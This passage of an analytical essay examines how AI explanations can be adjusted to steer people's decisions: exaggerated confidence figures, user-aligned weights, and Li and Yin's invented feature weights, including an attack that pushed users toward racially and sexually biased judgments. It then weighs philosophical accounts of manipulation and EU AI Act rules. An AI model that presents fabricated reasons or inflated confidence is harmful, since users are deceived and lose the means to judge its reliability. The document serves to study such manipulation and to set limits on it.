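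The altered figures improved accuracy on most of the four tasks, which also included recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right 90% and 87% of the time, than for the other two tasks, where it was right 78% of the time. When the researchers repeated the painting and city tasks with people in Britain, using the rule they had fitted to Americans, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities.

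A smaller follow-up on paintings, with 100 people in four groups, suggests why this works. Adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the real confidence figures and by 28.5 with the altered ones. It rose about as much, by 29.1 points, when the screen showed the same very high confidence for every answer, which gave users no information about which advice was more reliable.

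So the improvement probably had little to do with helping people understand probabilities. They were underusing advice that was right 90% of the time, and more forceful advice got more of them to follow it. Those who saw the altered figures got 82.7% of their answers right, but would have got 90% by copying the advice every time.

The conditions favoured exaggeration in other ways too. The advice, which was really the averaged answers of earlier participants standing in for an AI, was better than the average participant's own judgement on all four tasks, so pushing people towards it was usually right. Participants never learned which answers were correct, so they couldn't find out that the AI was less reliable than it looked. In the diagnosis experiments described earlier, where the doctors were slightly more accurate than the system, the same exaggeration could easily have done harm.

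Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users, and say it isn't suitable for practical use yet. Wording explanations to match a model's real confidence can also help. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people judged the accuracy of language models' answers better when the explanations did this.

### Mixing the user's reasons with the system's

An explanation can become more agreeable without any prediction of what the user will decide. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, first had 167 people make decisions without help, and inferred from these how much weight each person gave to different criteria. They then mixed those weights with the system's:

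$$v(\alpha)=\alpha\,v_{user}+(1-\alpha)\,v_{AI}$$

At α = 0 the explanation shows the system's own weights, and at α = 1 it shows only the user's. Each person made 50 further decisions, ten at each of five values of α, in random order. The mixing didn't change the advice, and the researchers didn't mention the mixing until afterwards.

Suppose the system recommends laryngitis for the hoarse boy, with weights of +0.50 for the clinic that sent the record, +0.20 for the hoarse voice, +0.05 for the recent cold and −0.15 for the tonsil pain. The doctor's own weights for the same items are 0, +0.40, +0.20 and −0.40. At α = 0.75, mixing the two sets lowers the clinic to about +0.13 and raises the voice to +0.35, so the clinic goes from the largest item in the explanation to the smallest. Mixing shrinks the reasons a user would not have thought of, including the bad ones that would have led the user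 to reject the advice.

Herman's conviction term produces the same kind of average (α = 0.75 corresponds to C = 3 in her formula). Yang and colleagues produced their average to measure its effect on people.

That effect depended on the decision. When people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, they agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75. When they judged whether someone would want a second date, a smaller adjustment of α = 0.25 was enough to raise agreement. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, agreement did not change significantly, but their trust and satisfaction rose. Yang and colleagues also report that alignment made people more uniformly susceptible, so individual differences protected them less.

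These results don't mean that anyone decided better, because agreement rises whether people accept right advice or wrong advice. The defendants' cases show that an explanation can earn a system more trust without giving people better grounds for it. It is somewhat reassuring that decisions about the defendants didn't change, but people may act on that trust later. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) warns of the opposite pattern, in which personalised advocacy changes people's decisions but not their opinion of the AI. It suggests showing people an unpersonalised version for comparison. In the boy's case, that version would put the clinic back at the top of the list.

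After the experiment, Yang and colleagues told participants about the adjustment and asked what they thought of it. For predictions about defendants, 71.8% objected to it, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. Participants were more willing to accept the adjustment for predictions about dating, but they still expected to be told.

Participants therefore objected most in the task where the adjustment had no detectable effect on decisions, and were more tolerant in the task where even the smallest adjustment had an effect. They were presumably thinking about how much was at stake for the defendant, which is a good reason to object. But designers can't treat people's tolerance of an adjustment as a sign that it has little influence on them.

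### Inventing weights that produce the decision

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) goes further, because it alters explanations without taking the system's own weights into account. Li and Yin first showed 272 people an AI's recommendations with feature weights from LIME or SHAP, some of which they had randomly enlarged or removed. They then trained a small neural network to predict each person's decision from the facts of the case, the recommendation and the weights. This user model gives the probability of each decision, and it predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

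To make an explanation, they choose a target decision and search for weights that should lead the user to it:

$$\min_{e}\;L\bigl(H(x,m,e),\,t\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i e_i\Bigr)=\operatorname{sign}(m)$$

Here e is the list of weights, H is the user model, x is the case, m is the system's recommendation (+1 or −1), t is the target decision, and L measures how far the predicted decision is from the target. The search starts from random weights between −1 and 1 and takes up to 100 steps. Each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that makes the target decision more likely. Li and Yin ran the search five times for each case and averaged the results.

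The only link to the system is the condition on the right, which says that the weights must still add up in favour of its recommendation. In practice the search treats this as a penalty of 0 or 1 and not as a strict rule. The condition also allows a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose the user model has learned that doctors accept laryngitis with probability

$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-S}},\qquad S=2\,e_{voice}+e_{cold}+2\,e_{tonsil}-e_{clinic}$$

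In words, doctors respond well to a large weight on the voice and badly to one on the clinic, and a strongly negative weight for the tonsil pain puts them off. Three explanations of the same recommendation could then be:

| | System's real weights | Altered so that doctors accept | Altered so that doctors reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | +0.50 | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| Hoarse voice | +0.20 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
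| Recent cold | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Tonsil pain | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| Total | +0.60 | +0.65 | +0.15 |
| Predicted acceptance | 41% | 85% | 18% |

All three totals are positive, so all three count as support for laryngitis. The second column even shows the clinic counting slightly against the diagnosis, although it was the main reason for it.

Li and Yin first tried the method as an attacker would, on four tasks. In the income task, the target answer was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. In the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for black defendants and "won't reoffend" for white ones. The other two tasks were to detect bias and toxic language in short texts, and the target answers depended on the text's political leaning or on which race it attacked. All participants in a task got the same AI recommendations for the same cases.

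In each task, decisions became less fair on one of two measures. For incomes and reoffending, people who saw the altered weights had a wider gap between groups in false positives (for example, predicting that someone will reoffend when they don't) than people who saw LIME or SHAP. For toxic language, the same difference was only marginally significant. For biased texts, the gap in false negatives widened. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports that an attacker can also use written explanations.

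The method requires no access to the AI. A company that supplied only the screen showing doctors another firm's diagnoses could use it with the patients' records, the recommendations and a log of how doctors had responded. Li and Yin conclude that such logs need better protection, which seems right because the user model can't be built without them.

The second evaluation used the same search, but the target was now the most likely correct answer. Li and Yin estimated this by combining a person's independent answer with the AI's, using the method of Kerrigan and colleagues. If the AI was probably right, the weights encouraged people to accept its advice, and if it was probably wrong, they encouraged people to reject it. People were significantly more accurate than with LIME or SHAP explanations when judging incomes, reoffending and biased texts. There was no significant difference for toxic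 language, perhaps because people already got more than 80% of those cases right.

Participants also rated the explanations for transparency, usefulness and four other qualities. Ratings of the benign versions did not differ significantly from those of LIME and SHAP, and ratings of the adversarial versions mostly did not either. The one clear exception was in the toxic language task, where people trusted the AI less with adversarial weights than with LIME. Each person saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with, so it would have been surprising if many had noticed something wrong. Still, when asked how well the explanations revealed the AI's decision process, people gave similar answers whether the weights came from the AI or from a search that started at random.

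The benign weights don't reveal that process either. Suppose two systems both diagnose the boy with laryngitis, one because of his voice and the other because of the clinic. If the target decision is the same, the search gives both systems the same explanation, apart from differences caused by the random starting point. A doctor therefore couldn't learn from these explanations, however many they read, that one of the systems relies on the clinic.

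Some of the numbers may not describe the user. If a weight has no effect on the predicted decision, the search leaves it at its random starting value. The average of five random starts is typically about 0.26 away from zero, which is larger than three of the four real weights in the table. The doctor might see +0.26 for the boy's age and wonder why age is relevant.

LIME and SHAP can also be wrong about the model, but a researcher can check them by changing an input and running the model again. With the altered weights, a researcher can check only whether they had the intended effect on the user's behaviour.

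People made more accurate decisions with the benign version than with explanations that tried to be faithful, which is a real argument for it. However, the useful information was the estimate of who was right, which the altered weights conveyed without disclosing it. A designer who has that estimate could show it openly, for example by telling the doctor that the system is often wrong about cases like this one and that pharyngitis now looks more likely. Li and Yin compared their altered weights with LIME and SHAP but not with a plain statement like this, so their results give no reason to think that hiding the estimate is necessary.

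## Telling correction from manipulation

Li and Yin's invented weights led people to better decisions, while a true statement about the boy's throat could lead a doctor to a worse one. So a designer can't tell whether an adjustment is manipulative just by checking whether it's true or improves decisions. Philosophers disagree about what else to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Pressure, such as nagging or threatening to sulk, matters least here, because an explanation rarely makes it unpleasant to ignore the advice.

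### Influence that people can't see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. An influence is hidden if people are unaware of it, or if it defeats assumptions they can usually rely on. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a packet can guess why it is there and roughly how it works, so the warning doesn't manipulate them. The same warning would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to print it so that smokers would switch to drinking.

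In another of their examples, someone who loves martinis but worries about gaining weight plans an evening of drinking, while agreeing it is a bad idea. Friends post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. The decision is better by the person's own standards, and the articles may be accurate. Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation, because the friends secretly intervened in the decision.

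The laryngitis paragraph is uncomfortably similar. A doctor would normally assume that the system shows everyone the same reasons. If the paragraph appeared only because the doctor had rated the system 3 out of 10 for trust, and nobody had explained that rule, the influence was hidden even if the medical content was sound. It might not count as manipulation under a narrower definition. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) counts online influence as manipulation only if it exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and low trust in a mediocre system isn't obviously a weakness.

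Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that people can manipulate others openly. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York. Her father, who thinks the city is too dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues reply that people who know someone is trying to make them feel guilty can take that into account. They call the influence coercion if the person can't resist it, and say that someone who could resist but doesn't has acted on a bad reason.

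This reply keeps the definition consistent, but it means that an obvious guilt trip isn't manipulation, which is hard to accept. It would also mean that disclosure always removes manipulation. A trading robot that announced it was stressing certain reasons to get people to buy would no longer be manipulating them, however poor those reasons were.

### Influence that bypasses or damages reasoning

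Manipulation might instead be defined as influence that bypasses reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. None of the adjustments described so far does this, because users see the explanation and think about it. A looser definition counts any non-rational influence, including the robot's raised voice. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that would also cover dressing up for a job interview, since one smart outfit is poor evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day.

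Some philosophers have responded by dropping the idea that manipulation bypasses people's reasoning. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's reasoning and interfere with it, so that people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Suppose the boy has laryngitis and the doctor accepts the diagnosis because the screen shows an invented weight of +0.70 for the hoarse voice. The boy gets the right treatment, but the doctor has relied on a false account of the system, so Renzo could still call this manipulation.

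His account does not specify which reasons count. A doctor has to respond to evidence about both the patient and the system, and an adjustment can improve one response while worsening the other.

### Influence that induces mistakes

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in an account that *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential. On this account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is most relevant. Manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards. Inflating a confidence figure is an attempt to create a false belief. A robot that raises its voice when giving a minor reason may say nothing false, but it draws attention away from more important reasons.

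Nagging is hard to fit into this account, because a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't tricking anyone. Noggle answers in a 2025 book that pressure makes people act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. It isn't clear that all nagging works this way, since a tired parent may sensibly decide that peace is worth the price of a phone.

For explanations, it matters more whose standards determine what counts as a fault. In Noggle's original version, manipulators try to induce what they regard as a fault. Other versions count anything that is in fact a fault. A developer who shows users feature weights, sincerely but wrongly believing them faithful, manipulates users only on the second version. Neither version easily fits the supporting paragraphs in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments. GPT-4o wrote them to be convincing whatever it "believed", so nobody had judged whether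 the reasons in each paragraph were good.

### Indifference to good reasons

Klenk's account fits this case better. He thinks people manipulate when they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person they are influencing. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that the word wrongly suggested laziness, even though a manipulator may plan very carefully. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they don't choose what to share based on whether it is true.

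DynEmph, which chose what the trading robot would stress, fits this description closely, because its formula ignores the quality of the reasons.

The account also helps with software that has no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests many versions of a screen and keeps those that produce more of some target behaviour. It could settle on tactics we would call manipulative if a person used them, even though nobody planned them. Susser and colleagues wouldn't call this manipulation, because they require someone to intend the influence to be hidden. It could be manipulation on a view like Klenk's if the designer took too little care to prevent it. That would cover Herman's worry about researchers who keep whichever explanations users rate highest.

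However, a person can care about reasons and still seem to manipulate. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna deliberately leaves out some true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead Bob. She gives him only reasons she considers sound, for a conclusion she believes is justified. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it wrongs Bob, who presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would find relevant.

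A defender of Klenk's view could reply that Anna cares about reasons when she chooses what to say, but decides what to leave out by how it would affect Bob's conclusion. Anna would answer that the facts she left out aren't good reasons. They would then disagree about whether Bob is entitled to judge that for himself and, like Breakey, I think he usually is.

### Nudges that give reasons

Thaler and Sunstein call gentle ways of steering people "nudges". Critics say nudges bypass deliberation. Levy (2017) argues in *Nudges in a post-truth world* that some nudges, which he calls "nudges to reason", make people respond better to evidence.

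He cites a study in which researchers corrected myths about Barack Obama's policies. The correction worked when it came from a conservative think tank on a conservative news channel, but when both were liberal, conservatives' attitudes to Obama became more negative. In another study, Republicans' corrections of myths about Obama's health reform worked on both liberals and conservatives.

Levy argues that picking the messenger engages people's reasoning, though it may seem to bypass it. Nobody can check everything, so people have to look for signs that a source is reliable and well-meaning. When a source says something against its own interests, that is some evidence that it is true.

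The same could apply to a diagnostic system. Its maker benefits when doctors accept its advice, so a doctor has some reason to take notice when the system presents evidence against its own diagnosis. Showing how often the system has been right about similar children would also give the doctor a reason to take notice. Inflating the system's stated confidence also relies on the doctor's habit of looking for signs of reliability, but the sign is false, so Levy's argument doesn't support it.

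Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that nudges to reason respect autonomy. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, replied that Keeling had shown at most that such nudges may threaten autonomy when people use them in certain ways and circumstances. That threat could arise here if a company had its system volunteer trivial doubts to seem honest, because doctors who reasoned well from that apparent honesty would trust the system too much. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, describes the general problem that people can reason well while being nudged and designers can exploit this for their own ends.

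A stronger version of Levy's argument is that well-designed nudges in general give people reasons, so refusing to nudge can deprive people of good reasons. One objection is that, by the same reasoning, some brain interventions carried out without consent would also seem to give people reasons.

### Notes that describe the influence

If users often can't see how a system is influencing them, the system could be designed to show them. A preliminary proposal based on Klenk's view would attach layered notes of four kinds, called explanatory metadata, to a language model's outputs. In the boy's case, the doctor might learn from an informative note that the paragraph covers only reasons for laryngitis, from a justificatory note why hoarseness supports that diagnosis, from a causal note that a low trust rating triggered the paragraph, and from a precautionary note that the system is often wrong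 at this level of confidence.

Some of these notes are easier to make accurate than others. A simple rule triggers the paragraph when trust falls below 5, so ordinary software can accurately record that the rule was triggered. A note the language model wrote about its own reasoning could be as unfaithful as any other written rationale. Doctors might also ignore four extra notes, so the one about the trigger is probably the best to start with.

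### Four questions for a designer

A designer doesn't have to decide which account of manipulation is correct before using them. Together they suggest four questions about any adjustment:

1. Is everything in the explanation true of the system?
2. Would the same rule weaken the case for the advice when the advice is weak?
3. Would the adjustment still work if the user knew about it?
4. Does it leave the user better able to judge the next case?

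The first comes mainly from Noggle's concern with false beliefs, although "true of the system" is a stricter standard than "true". For example, hoarseness is a sign of laryngitis, but a screen that gives it as the system's reason is inaccurate if the system relied on the clinic instead.

The second question tests for the indifference that Klenk describes. A designer can answer it by running the rule on past cases where the system's advice was wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason's rule for distrustful users fails because it adds supporting reasons even when the system's confidence is only 55%. A rule that pointed out whichever symptoms the doctor had overlooked could pass, because those symptoms would sometimes count against the advice.

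The third question is close to what Breakey calls a sunlight test. He objects that rational manipulation can't work if the other person understands it and consents. Here, "work" has to mean helping people decide correctly, since an adjustment that only increased acceptance could keep doing so after users knew about it. An adjustment can also pass the test and still be secret. The friends' articles might have kept the martini lover sober even if the friends had announced their plan, but in that case they had little excuse for hiding it.

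The fourth question comes from the concern that manipulation damages reasoning. A "no" to this question is weaker evidence of manipulation than a "no" to the others, because a plain recommendation may teach the user nothing without manipulating anyone. A "no" becomes serious when the adjustment leaves people with a false idea of when to rely on the system.

### True but one-sided explanations

The first question has a loophole. In the earlier example, the system's real weights were +0.50 for the clinic, +0.20 for the hoarse voice, +0.05 for the recent cold and −0.15 for the tonsil pain. Suppose the screen shows only the voice and the cold. Both numbers are accurate, but a doctor would probably conclude that the system relied mainly on symptoms. If we ignore plus and minus signs, these two items make up only 0.25 of a total of 0.90, or 28%.

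A company can mislead people like this without hiding part of a list. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, point out that a single output usually has many technically correct explanations. They used several methods to find what would have changed a model's decision to reject one person's credit application. One method changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, while another changed only the figure for other investments.

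This lets a company switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it gets an explanation it likes. Goethals and colleagues imagine a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan. The explanation may be true, but it conceals the discrimination.

Breakey's distinction between emphasis and suppression helps separate correction from manipulation. Putting the strongest reasons first is fine, and lack of time or space can excuse leaving some out, but only until there has been a chance to mention them. Putting an awkward fact in the small print also counts as suppression if the purpose was to hide it. But a one-sided case is not rational manipulation if the other person has a compelling reason to expect one, as people do with a salesperson.

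The heading also matters. A doctor who sees a panel headed "Arguments for laryngitis" knows to look for the other side, but would reasonably assume that one headed "Why the system chose laryngitis" gives all the main reasons. The first question should therefore cover what a reasonable user would infer from the explanation as well as what it states. The screen with only the voice and the cold fails if it is headed "Why the system chose laryngitis", but it could pass as "Arguments for laryngitis" if the doctor could easily find the rest.

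### Five adjustments compared

The table applies the questions to five adjustments from the earlier sections. The answers in the last two columns are partly guesses, because they depend on how users would react.

| Adjustment | True of the system? | Weaker case for weak advice? | Works if known? | Helps with the next case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of weights, on request | Yes, if the method is faithful | Yes | Yes | Probably |
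| Counter-explanation at high trust | Yes, if labelled as arguments | Yes, if based on the model's own doubts | Probably | Possibly |
| Emphasis chosen to move the user | The words may be, but the stress can mislead | No | Doubtful | No |
| Altered confidence | No | Partly | No | No |
| Weights invented to produce the right decision | No | Yes | No | No |

The full list would be acceptable under all the accounts, because the doctor asked for it and it would expose the clinic. The designer should still choose the method for calculating the weights before seeing the case. Otherwise, the company could pick a method that produces a convenient list.

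The accounts disagree more about counter-explanations. Susser and colleagues would call them manipulative if doctors don't know that high trust triggers them. Noggle and Renzo would have little objection if the doubts were sound and relevant. Klenk's verdict would depend on how the system chose them. Srinivasan and Thomason's version with LLaMA took each counter-argument from the model's own attempts, so the doubt reflects some real uncertainty. Telling doctors the rule in advance would answer the objection about secrecy, and the arguments could still work.

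The accounts disagree about when emphasis manipulates. On some days, the reason most likely to move a trader towards DynEmph's target may also be the best reason available. Noggle could accept the emphasis on those days because it draws attention to the right thing, but Klenk could not, because the system would have stressed a poor reason just as readily. Susser and colleagues would object to the hidden target, even though everyone can hear the robot raise its voice. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the Contrarians noticed the pressure and resisted it, which would suggest that this kind of emphasis works less well once people see its purpose.

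Altering the displayed confidence counts as manipulation under almost every account. The rule in the earlier example turned 80% into 92%, or odds of 4 to 1 into about 11 to 1. It still showed less confidence for weaker advice, so it partly passes the second question. But a user who knew the rule could divide the odds by 2.7 to recover the original 80%, and the exaggeration would no longer have its intended effect.

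The best defence of altered confidence is that it made some decisions more accurate. That might justify altering confidence, but it doesn't show that doing so isn't manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that manipulation is presumptively wrong but can be justified, for example when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Even then, an honest method would be better if one were available. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' painting task, for example, a designer could first try telling people how often the advice was right.

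The invented weights are the hardest case for anyone who judges an adjustment by its results. They push people towards whichever answer is probably right, so they do better on the second question than Srinivasan and Thomason's supporting explanations. Someone who cared only about whether the doctor reached the right diagnosis might call them a correction. Noggle and Renzo could both object that the doctor reached it through false beliefs about the system, and would still hold those beliefs when seeing the next patient.

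## Consent, disclosure and legal limits

A doctor could ask a diagnostic system to challenge doubtful diagnoses, which would answer much of the complaint about hidden influence. But other people also have a stake in the explanation, and the doctor's agreeing once, perhaps without reading the terms, may not be enough.

### Who can authorise an adjustment

The developer builds the system, the hospital buys it and employs the doctor, and the doctor uses it. EU law calls the hospital the deployer, the party that puts a system to professional use. The deployer and the employer are usually the same organization, but an agency may employ a temporary doctor while the hospital runs the software. A doctor in private practice who chose the tool would be both user and deployer.

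The developer, hospital, doctor and patient have different interests. The developer gains when doctors accept its system's advice. The hospital wants fewer mistakes but also shorter appointments and cheaper tests. In the earlier biopsy example, a hospital short of money might want a biopsy only when the probability of disease is above 50%, while the doctor would do one at 30%. An explanation that made the doctor comfortable about skipping the test would save money, and the hospital could describe it as correcting the doctor. The doctor wants the right diagnosis but also wants to finish on time and avoid blame. The patient has the most at stake but usually doesn't see the explanation.

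Employers can reasonably set procedures. A hospital, for example, can require a checklist, a second opinion or a ten-second pause without asking each doctor, because the doctors can see the requirement and argue against it. But it can't reasonably consent on a doctor's behalf to the AI showing a false confidence figure, because the doctor is accountable for the diagnosis.

Even a doctor who asks an AI system to exaggerate its confidence can give only limited consent. The exaggeration would work only while the doctor forgot about it, like a watch set five minutes fast to avoid being late. The doctor would also be accepting a risk for patients who had not agreed to it.

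Employees' consent means less if they could be penalized for refusing. Srinivasan and Thomason's rules trigger adjustments only when trust is below 5 or above 8. If managers could see which doctors rated the system low, a cautious doctor could enter 6 every time, which would turn off the adjustments and make the ratings useless. A hospital that wants honest ratings should probably hide them from anyone who assesses the doctors.

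### Consent each time, consent in advance, or a switch

Before every adjustment, the system could ask, "Would you like to see evidence against your diagnosis?" The doctor then knows what is coming and can refuse. But the question itself influences the doctor by suggesting that something is wrong. It also interrupts the doctor's work, ten times in 30 cases if trust were extreme in a third of them. And the doctors who most need a correction may be the most likely to refuse, because they feel sure.

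Doctors could instead consent in advance by choosing a setting such as "When my diagnosis differs from the system's, show me the strongest evidence I seem to have missed." They would choose calmly, before they had a diagnosis to defend. But they would be consenting only to what the setting describes. A doctor who agrees to see missed evidence hasn't agreed to a rule that always favors the system's diagnosis, or to one that changes the confidence figure.

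Advance consent is weak when it is too general. *Explainability + Trust*, a design guide from Google's research group on people and AI (PAIR), describes someone who installs a navigation app and accepts all its terms, including calendar access. Later, an alert to leave in five minutes for an appointment surprises them because they had forgotten or never noticed the permission. The guide recommends naming the data source in the alert and offering a way to opt out there. It also suggests reminding people of their settings when their context changes. By the same reasoning, a doctor who agreed to corrections in a general clinic should get a reminder when they move to intensive care.

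The same guide treats some adjustment as ordinary good design, and says designers can use explanations to encourage more or less trust depending on the stakes. For instance, a navigation app could warn someone driving to an airport that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour. Few people would want to be asked for consent before seeing this warning. It is true, it depends on the destination rather than on an estimate of the driver's judgement, and it helps the driver decide whether to check another source.

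Another option is to show a notice that the system has adjusted the explanation, with a switch that would bring up the version everyone else gets in one click. This is most useful when the adjustment removes or shrinks something, as when mixing in the doctor's own weights pushed the clinic to the bottom of the list. When the adjustment only adds a paragraph, a label identifying what triggered it is nearly as useful.

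Few people engage with explanations at all, so many users probably won't click to see the standard version. For those who do, reading it second may not undo the effect of the adjusted one. Showing the standard explanation first and marking the adjustment as an addition would be safer. For routine corrections, advance consent with a label and a switch seems best. Asking each time makes more sense for rare adjustments, or for ones that rely on information the doctor wouldn't expect the system to use.

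### Whether nudges survive disclosure

The best-known experiments on whether an influence still works after people are told about it use defaults, the options that take effect unless someone chooses otherwise. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) found that defaults still influenced people, whether they learned about the default before or after choosing. Participants completed a hypothetical advance directive, a document setting out which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. Those told afterwards could then revise their answers.

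In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) report a laboratory experiment on paying to reduce carbon emissions. A default amount raised contributions, and telling people about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference.

These nudges didn't depend on secrecy, which is encouraging, but the results apply only partly to explanations. A default still saves people effort when they know why it is there. An explanation works mainly by changing what people believe, so learning how the system chose it can change its value as evidence.

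Suppose a doctor assumes that the system adds a supporting paragraph to 80% of its right diagnoses and 40% of its wrong ones. Seeing a paragraph would then double the odds the doctor gives to the diagnosis being right, so a doctor who was 50% confident would become 67% confident before reading it. If the system really adds the paragraph whenever the doctor's trust is low, its presence isn't evidence that the diagnosis is right, and the doctor should stay at 50% until reading the reasons. Disclosing the rule would make the paragraph less persuasive, but only by removing this unjustified increase in confidence.

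Defaults are also usually the same for everyone, while a note such as "shown because you rated the system 3 out of 10" singles a person out. Some doctors might resent that and reject good advice. Each of these experiments also involved only a single decision or a short session, whereas a doctor might see the same note every week for years. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect that sound adjustments will still work when disclosed, but they don't show that any particular one will.

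### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explain the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). It applies only if four conditions are all met:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
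2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The person then makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

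Developers and deployers can both break this ban. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur.

On the Commission's reading, a system can be manipulative without anyone intending it, because it can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. That could include a system trained on users' ratings of its explanations. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques also include misdirection, which is drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice the rest. A trading robot that stressed certain reasons could come close to this if it handled real money.

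As the Commission describes it, making an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. On that reading, hiding what triggered an explanation counts against the designer even when the explanation is true. The Commission also draws on consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if the way it is presented distorts someone's decision.

However, the harm condition leaves a lot outside the ban. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It isn't prohibited, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Many philosophers would still call the chatbot manipulative, so a designer can't assume that a system is free of manipulation because it falls outside the ban.

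Consent helps legally as well as ethically. The Commission accepts a language-teaching system that uses subliminal techniques if users are told about them and freely choose the system. *Recital 29* of the Act also protects lawful medical treatment that meets the required standards, such as explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. That consent comes from the person receiving treatment, so it wouldn't obviously cover a system that influences the doctor.

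Another ban prevents employers from using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Using a camera to look for distrust in a doctor's face might violate this ban if distrust counts as an emotion, but asking the doctor to type a trust rating would not.

### Which duties apply now

Most of the Act's detailed requirements cover high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed those. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It left the general start date of 2 August 2026 alone, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows, but gave later dates to the high-risk requirements. In October 2026 the position is as follows:

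| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(1) | Telling people they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Explanations for people affected by a decision | 2 August 2026, but its present effect is unclear |
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring | Transparency and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
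| Articles 13 and 14, for products in Annex I, such as many medical devices | Transparency and human oversight | 2 August 2028 |

A diagnostic system will usually belong in the last row. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the new requirements only if their design later changes significantly. Developers and deployers of such systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. Adding trust-based explanations to an old system might count as a significant change, depending on how regulators interpret the phrase.

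The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applies. Hospitals and developers now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Training doctors to recognise adjusted explanations would be a sensible measure, but the law doesn't specifically require it.

### Transparency, oversight and the right to an explanation

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, developers will have to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly, and supply instructions describing what the system can do and where it fails. If a system changes its explanations depending on how much a doctor trusts it, the hospital deploying it could hardly interpret them without knowing the rule. But Article 13 covers informing the deployer, so the rule could be in a manual that the doctor never opens.

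Article 14 is more relevant to the doctor's case. It requires developers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limitations and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. Showing a counter-explanation to a very trusting doctor fits this aim well. The article does not mention the opposite tendency to reject good advice, so a developer who adds supporting reasons for distrustful doctors can't cite the same wording.

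Awareness of automation bias may not change much by itself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also think the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Their argument seems right for hospitals, where a doctor with four minutes per patient may know about the bias and still accept whatever the system outputs.

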